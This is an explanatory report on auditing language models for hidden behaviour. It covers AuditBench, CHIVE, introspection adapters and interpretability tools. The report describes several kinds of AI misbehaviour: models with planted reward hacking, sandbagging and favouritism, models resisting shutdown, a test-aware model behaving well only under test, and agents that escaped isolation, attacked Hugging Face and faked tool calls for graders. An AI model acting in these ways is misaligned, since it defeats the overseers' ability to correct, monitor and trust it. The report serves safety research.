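The white-box tools did best on models that had learned from documents and only imitated the rewritten answers, where the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The researchers had tuned their tools on six of the 14 models in this group, so the gain may be slightly overstated. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, the difference was less than a point. On the KTO models, the white-box tools made the agent worse on average, by 3.5 points for behaviours learned from documents and 3.8 for those learned from conversations.

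The training method also explains most of the success of scaffolded text completion, the best black-box tool. It found 86.6% of the behaviours in one group of document-trained models and 82.6% in the other. All four groups are the same size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 will tend to continue a plain text with similar material. Microsoft's scanner exploits a similar tendency. A behaviour learned in ordinary training would not come with thousands of documents describing it.

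The KTO models trained on conversations were the hardest to audit. On these models, nine of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of the four groups most resembles a future model with a real hidden behaviour.

The tools did help in some cases. One document-trained model, which was among those used for tuning, was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, which listed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle, and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling or text completion. No white-box tool helped with the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff, but user sampling did. When the scaffolded version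 made the model write user messages, many of the imagined users said that they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

The comparison somewhat favoured the scaffolded tools, which let the agent follow up a suspicion by asking for more inputs of a certain kind. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle returned fixed results for 50 general prompts, and the oracle answered the same question every time. The agent could not use them to examine the model's activations in a conversation it had found suspicious. AuditBench therefore shows how much these versions of the tools helped, which may be less than the methods could achieve.

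### Why a tool that shows the answer may not help

The researchers also judged each tool's output without an agent, by asking whether it contained strong evidence for the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but hardly improved the audits. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often underuse good tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often made the model start with words it would probably have said anyway. Scaffolding helps mainly because it handles the tool use for the agent.

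Tools can also mislead an agent. Agents that had read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with some behaviours. With it, 41 of 64 audits caught a model that deferred to users who were wrong, up from 17 without it. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 to 37. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have.

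An agent may have the relevant evidence and still fail to interpret it. For the model that wrote test results into its code, the sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more excited as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but agents mistook it for flattery.

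Published demonstrations of audit tools often avoid this last problem because the researchers already know what they planted, as with the "chocolate" tokens in Diff Mining. AuditBench measures the harder task of finding the explanation without that knowledge, but allows ten guesses, which makes the task easier. In a real audit, somebody would still have to find out which guess was right.

A stronger agent might narrow the gap. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study began, and the researchers expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve.

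### An accidental habit in the planted models

Some of the first AuditBench models kept writing after the end of a reply, adding a message from the user and sometimes answering it. A language model found this unintended fault when it scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviour. The fault appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts that were then checked more closely, nearly all of them from KTO models.

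The cause was a mistake in the KTO data. In 11.2% of the training pairs, on average, the answer the model was trained to imitate was a user's message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran all the experiments. In the worst model, the share of replies with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

Finding this habit did not require access to activations, but it was crude enough for anyone to recognise in a transcript. The researchers then compared the replies and activations of three retrained models with those of the base model and noticed milder side effects. The retrained models sometimes invented facts, such as the number of weights in PRISM-4, went off topic or wrote something inappropriate. The researchers accept that these checks could have missed subtler habits.

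### Training a model to describe its own habits

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) plant known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then train a single low-rank adapter to make each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor attaches this adapter to a new model with the same base and asks the same questions.

On the original AuditBench models, before the KTO correction, the investigator agent succeeded 59% of the time with this adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. With the adapter, the version of Llama trained to exploit its graders also disclosed 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without it. But it never disclosed that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model, which caused all 52.

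The adapter can also produce false confessions. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperform on tests said they did something like this in 33.0% of their replies, but AuditBench models without this behaviour also said so in 15.8% of theirs.

One experiment used two AuditBench behaviours to test whether an adapter helps a model report behaviours it had before the adapter was trained. The model reported a behaviour in 22% to 26% of its replies when the researchers planted it after training the adapter, but in only 8% to 10% when they trained the adapter on a model that already had it. Without an adapter, the model never reported it. Both behaviours were planted, so the result may not hold for natural ones, but it suggests that a tool trained to report what has changed will often miss what was there from the start.

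### How CHIVE finds and explains natural behaviours

CHIVE looks for strange behaviour in released models that nobody has tampered with. It has four steps, which one example illustrates well. A user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function calculates

floor(r × max) + min,

where r is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" means rounding down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma said that it lay between 2 and 9.

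1. **Sample.** The program runs the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 replies to each. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of its 30 replies.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and rates how unexpected the behaviour is. If it is strange enough and occurs at least 30% of the time, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that can identify it in a single reply. The wording of this question stays fixed from then on.
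3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies and measures how often the behaviour occurs now. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits. When it renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies.
4. **Verify.** Another model checks whether the experiments support the explanation.

Tests with other parameter names confirmed the explanation. "Upper" and "lower" also led to the mistake, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma had relied on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic. This is close to the definition of a shortcut, since parameters called max and min usually do give the limits of a range. Like Pfungst's tests on Clever Hans, this method changes only the suspected cue.

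The investigations found many other odd causes. Either Gemma or a large Qwen model the researchers also studied turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story remained a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted". Each investigation costs one to two dollars in Opus fees, so the researchers could run thousands.

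### Predicting the effect of an edit

The experiments provide questions with known answers. Each question contains a claim that a particular edit to the prompt changes how often a particular behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out anything in between. Renaming the parameters of randomNum reduced the rate of mistakes by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each one comes from an idea that the investigating agent considered worth testing.

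A second agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder. They could read activations but not change them, since an agent that could edit the prompt would run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

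The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones, based on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3 8B and a reasoning model. Allowing more calls or more tokens per call made almost no difference. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success. A weak agent may explain part of the AuditBench results, but it is a less likely explanation here.

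### Why the readings gave no gain

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The NLA changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four fifths of these changes were towards "the edit has no effect". As a result, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and the two shifts roughly cancelled out.

Examples from earlier runs suggest how this happens. In one, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would still recommend it if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the reminder would change nothing. In another example, Gemma wrote a story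 about an actor's secret charity work for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". The descriptions did not connect the word "Crew" with charity, so the predictor again expected no effect from replacing "Crew" with "Fans". It was wrong, because the replacement removed the charity work from the story.

Descriptions can also be misleading. When asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly attributed Gemma's choice to the streamer's fame.

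According to Karvonen and colleagues, the main problem is that the tools describe what is present but not what causes what. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but the predictor already had access to both. The output stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading every token of the conversation, instead of the ones the predictor had chosen, raised this to only 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information, but combining them with the predictor's own estimate raised the AUROC by just 0.001.

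The researchers leave open whether the causes are missing from the activations or current tools fail to extract them. If the causes are missing, an auditor would have to trace them through the weights. Otherwise, training the tools on CHIVE's data might help.

They also trained models to predict the effects of edits on themselves. Qwen3 8B improved a lot and came close to Opus 4.8, which had not been trained for the task. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. Both models seem to have learned about Qwen from the examples, without using any private knowledge of their own workings.

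### Whether planted habits are too easy to find

Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders had all helped in earlier tests on fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference is whether the answer already appears in the text. In a Taboo model, the secret word is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. When Gemma misreads a function because of its parameter names, those names are in the prompt along with many other details that might have caused the error, so nothing seems out of place.

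Narrow training can leave traces even in a model's activations on unrelated text, as the earlier work on fine-tuning showed. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the chance of finding a habit depends on how it was planted. They used two small models with about a billion weights each and three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They planted each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often.

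The most realistic method added the habit while the model was still being trained as an assistant. The researchers repeated the training stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but altered some of the pairs. The altered pairs made up less than 2.5% of the data, according to a summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*. The researchers also made "student" models, each of which learned a habit only from the answers of another model that already had it.

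On average, activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the models trained directly, 16.3% in the students, and 10.8% in the models that had picked it up during assistant training. All these figures come from comparisons with a version of the model that lacked the habit. The tools generally did worse without such a version.

Few other patterns were consistent. The method that produced the most readable habit for cakes did not always do so for submarines, and the ranking of methods could change with the base model. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made habits harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and no different in four. This conflicts with the earlier finding that unrelated data hides the traces of fine-tuning, possibly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the habit constant, whereas some models in the earlier work had also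 learned less. Rewriting the submarine data with a language model was enough to make the habit harder to read, although the models showed it just as often.

The models were tiny and the habits trivial, so the percentages may not carry over to a model like Llama 3.3 70B. But AuditBench found the same kind of variation at that size, and its four groups were not matched for how strongly they showed the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a result from a single model with a planted behaviour means little by itself. They also expect habits acquired earlier in training to be even harder to detect.

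### Comparing the two tests

AuditBench requires an auditor to find out what is wrong with a model without being told where to look, as in a real audit. Its weakness is that every target behaviour was trained in on purpose. It gives good evidence that varied, large-scale questioning finds more of these behaviours than current activation tools do, at least when the behaviours were learned from documents. For the hardest models, it shows only that nothing tested was much better than chatting with the model. The agent also had no base model to compare with, so AuditBench leaves out the approach that has worked best on narrow fine-tuning.

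CHIVE uses natural behaviours, but its predictor does not have to discover anything, because the question already names the behaviour and the suspected cause. The answers come from edited prompts, so the test covers only causes that a person can change in the prompt. In a comment on the forum version of the study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Samuel Marks calls it a fair test in which the tools could have helped, and says that the result lowered his opinion of them. He adds that the test favours methods based on inputs and outputs. He would expect more from activation tools where such methods are hard to apply, for example if a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test without saying so. Researchers could check for that by making the test more realistic, but a convincing scenario in which a model could kill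 someone is very hard to build.

That defence is reasonable, but it means using the tools in cases where nobody can check them. Karvonen and colleagues accept that finding a concept such as concealment in a model's activations can be valuable even if its effect is unknown, but they object to inferring from this alone that the concept caused the model's behaviour. For example, the finding that a model saw its way around a permission check as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the check. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone has changed the prompt or the activations and observed the effect. Anthropic ran such a test for the model that gave even numbers to earn a reward, but not for the "No_macro_used" line.

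They also recommend reporting what a reader could have concluded from the conversation alone, and they applied this to Anthropic's best examples. They described the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses. For the replies in Russian, Opus 4.1 named the badly translated training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. For the memorised wrong answers, both succeeded every time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced what they mentioned. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one to pursue, whereas the NLA pointed to a foreign language before the reply had begun. Still, a guess would have been enough to justify searching the training data, and that search established the cause.

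Neither study tests whether activation tools help an auditor discover an unsuspected habit that arose by accident. One way to get closer would be to use models that hide things for reasons unrelated to the test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using Chinese models that censor their answers and may have learned facts they don't state.

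## What limits audits of the largest models

AuditBench's main models have 70 billion weights, but the leading models are much larger. An influential early study of sparse autoencoders, in 2023, used a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The company Goodfire has since built the infrastructure to run standard interpretability methods on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. At that size, the methods are expensive and still leave out a lot.

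### Training and running the tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B's natural language autoencoder (NLA) took 576 processor-hours and raised the share of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. If processor time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would need about 21,000 processor-hours, or fewer if it uses only some of its weights for each token. The researchers warn that training an NLA may take too much computing to be practical for the leading models, although Anthropic did train one for Claude Opus 4.6.

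A sparse autoencoder also takes a lot of computation to train. Suppose a developer trained one as large as OpenAI's, with 2.1 million features and 136 billion tokens, on a model with 70 billion weights and activations of 8,192 numbers. For each token, running the model up to its middle layer takes about 70 billion operations, and computing the feature scores takes another 34 billion. The total for all the tokens is about 1.4 × 10²² operations. A processor performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need roughly 10,000 hours, not counting the updates to the autoencoder's weights.

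The tools' compute requirements differ far more once they are in use. In this example, calculating the feature scores for one activation takes about a quarter of the compute the model uses to process one token. An NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so each description takes about 500 times as much compute as processing one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run an NLA on every token while a commercial model is in training, but think that sparse autoencoders or simple probes might need little enough compute to be practical.

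### Reading a session of several million tokens

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

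The investigators worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They apparently read no activations or weights. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, writes that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. Anyone who can run a model can recompute its activations from a transcript, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and the investigators could not query it.

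Activations would have offered a check on the transcripts, which the agents expected a grader to read and looked for ways to falsify. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, though as far as METR could tell, these were all small tests. However, the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning and often discussed cheating openly. Activations would matter more for a model that kept such plans out of its reasoning.

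The transcripts also allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to read everything with an NLA. METR describes many of them as millions of tokens long. The table's figures are based on an assumed average of 3 million tokens per transcript and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens of NLA output.

| What the auditor reads | NLA output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random tokens from one transcript | 25,000 tokens | $0.25 |
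| 10,000 tokens from one transcript | 5 million tokens | $50 |
| One whole transcript | 1.5 billion tokens | $15,000 |
| All 1,300 transcripts | 1.95 trillion tokens | $19.5 million |

The cost in the last row is almost 50 times the $400,000 or so in credits that METR used for its entire investigation. That cost covers only one layer, and another model would have to read the descriptions.

Sampling takes little compute, but 50 random tokens from a transcript of 3 million have less than a 1% chance of including any of a revealing 500-token passage. An auditor could run a low-compute probe on every token and use the NLA only on the tokens it flags, but would then miss anything the probe can't detect.

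### Hours of human work

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI to answer seven questions about the incident. They could not read the transcripts themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages.

These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that it was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

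METR still thinks the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. But the example suggests that automating an audit turns much of the human work into checking. CHIVE's investigations are cheap partly because an experiment can test each explanation, whereas an incident involving 1,200 agents is harder to rerun.

### What the tools leave out

The NLA for Opus 4.6 failed to reconstruct 39% of the variance in the model's activations, but the share of the model's concepts it missed could be higher or lower. Suppose the subject of a conversation accounts for 99% of the variance in an activation and a hidden aim accounts for the other 1%. A tool that captured the subject perfectly and ignored the aim would reconstruct 99% of the variance but be useless for finding the aim. Conversely, some of the variance the NLA missed may be unimportant.

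Evidence suggests that at least part of what sparse autoencoders miss is meaningful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team notes that larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones failed to reconstruct. It describes the remaining error as significant, with no sign of disappearing.

Rare concepts are especially easy to miss. For the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit its graders, an autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual biases but none for the idea that reward models have biases. In earlier work on the same model, investigator agents succeeded only when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents about these biases. An auditor looking for an unplanned habit would not know which documents to include.

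Attribution graphs built from autoencoder features have the same gaps, because a concept without a feature cannot appear in the graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. An agent session contains far too many outputs for an auditor to study a graph for each.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

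The DeepMind team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but it says in the same post that progress had been disappointing and that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of reasoning.

Models usually choose each token partly at random, which makes gradient-based attribution difficult. These methods estimate the effect of a small change, but a small change to a token's probability, such as raising "Wait" from 30% to 31%, usually leaves the text unchanged. When the text does change, the model may reconsider its whole answer. Tool calls and further turns of conversation add more steps where this can happen. Self-repair is another problem. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which hides what the disabled part was doing.

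The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced its decision. It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Only later did it test how useful they were on practical tasks. The researchers had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovering unexpected things, but that people who already know what they are looking for should build a data set for it instead.

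They now recommend choosing a concrete safety goal, finding a task that stands in for it on today's models, and starting with the simplest method. Within two weeks, they try to get a clear sign of whether an idea is working.

In one investigation, researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. They read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. The investigation required no access to the model's activations. However, other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given such an instruction.

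Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 test scenarios, but according to Henry, it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activations away from directions associated with this suspicion, some of which came from a single pair of prompts, one describing the scenario as fictional and the other as real. Misbehaviour rose to 8% or 9% at most, and stayed below 5% in most settings. Steering in random directions did not have this effect. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the case to argue for simple methods that researchers can test on current models.

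The result is hard to interpret. The DeepMind post describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test, but Henry reports that Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The directions may also have contained something related to misbehaviour itself. The DeepMind researchers doubt this but think it is important to check, and random directions would not rule it out.

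### The case for fuller understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which can reveal that several assumptions were wrong at once. Understanding why a safety method works should also help researchers predict when it will fail, which matters because future systems may be very different from today's.

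Gao cites circuits as evidence of progress. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that carries out a particular behaviour. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Newer work explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day. But this required training new models designed to be easy to read, and a day per simple behaviour would still be far too slow for a large model. Every existing method also scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of.

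One reader replied that full understanding is impossible, because a person could never rule out that some structure elsewhere in the network invalidates an explanation. Another defended the goal of full understanding because, in their view, developers who train against a simple warning signal teach the model to hide it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both views are partly right but incomplete.

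The disagreement is partly about what an audit before release has to establish. DeepMind's approach is well suited to explaining a behaviour someone has already noticed. Gao's would be more useful for showing that a model has no hidden aim, but no current method comes close to doing that for a large model.

### How readable single neurons are

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret, as the same neuron often responded to things that appeared unrelated. If neurons can be interpreted after all, auditors could avoid training an autoencoder and the reconstruction error it introduces, since neurons are part of the network itself.

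On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay arguing that most neurons are interpretable. One example is a neuron in an early image network that responded to both animal faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes. It also responds to cats and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

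Cammarata thinks many neurons start with one concept and add related ones during training. A neuron in a language model might respond to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron responded to two unrelated concepts.

| Model | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | about 70% have one main meaning |
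| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | preliminary audit | about 90% of "poles" have one main job |

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that roughly 7% of the poles in Qwen3-32B had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

As Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, these figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that readability rose from 1.7% to 90%. The 2026 work used better AI tools and a different model, and its 90% is a share of poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron), not of whole neurons. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two readable poles. If the two sides were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main function on each side.

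Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability work, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and does not think the findings change the big picture much. Hindustan Times also reports a concern that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something quite different when another neuron is also active.

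If a behaviour depends on 20 poles chosen at random, and each has a 90% chance of having one main job, the chance that all 20 do is only about 12%. Even then, the auditor would have to work out what they do together. The auditor may also mislabel a neuron by looking at too narrow a set of examples. Henry mentions a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to represent one simple concept until researchers tried a different data set.

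Other work supports the more optimistic view. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, and this design may also help. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee compared such models with ordinary ones by training probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. Neurons in the subnetworks mixed concepts less than neurons in ordinary models, and the difference grew when each token used a smaller share of the subnetworks.

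Evidence on the very largest models is still limited. Goodfire has examined a model with trillions of weights, but Henry notes that the company calls its audits preliminary and its one published graph at that size "a hand-picked slice". The percentages also measure only how well a description fits a neuron. A test like AuditBench or CHIVE, in which investigator agents were given these descriptions, would show whether the descriptions help more than autoencoder features did.
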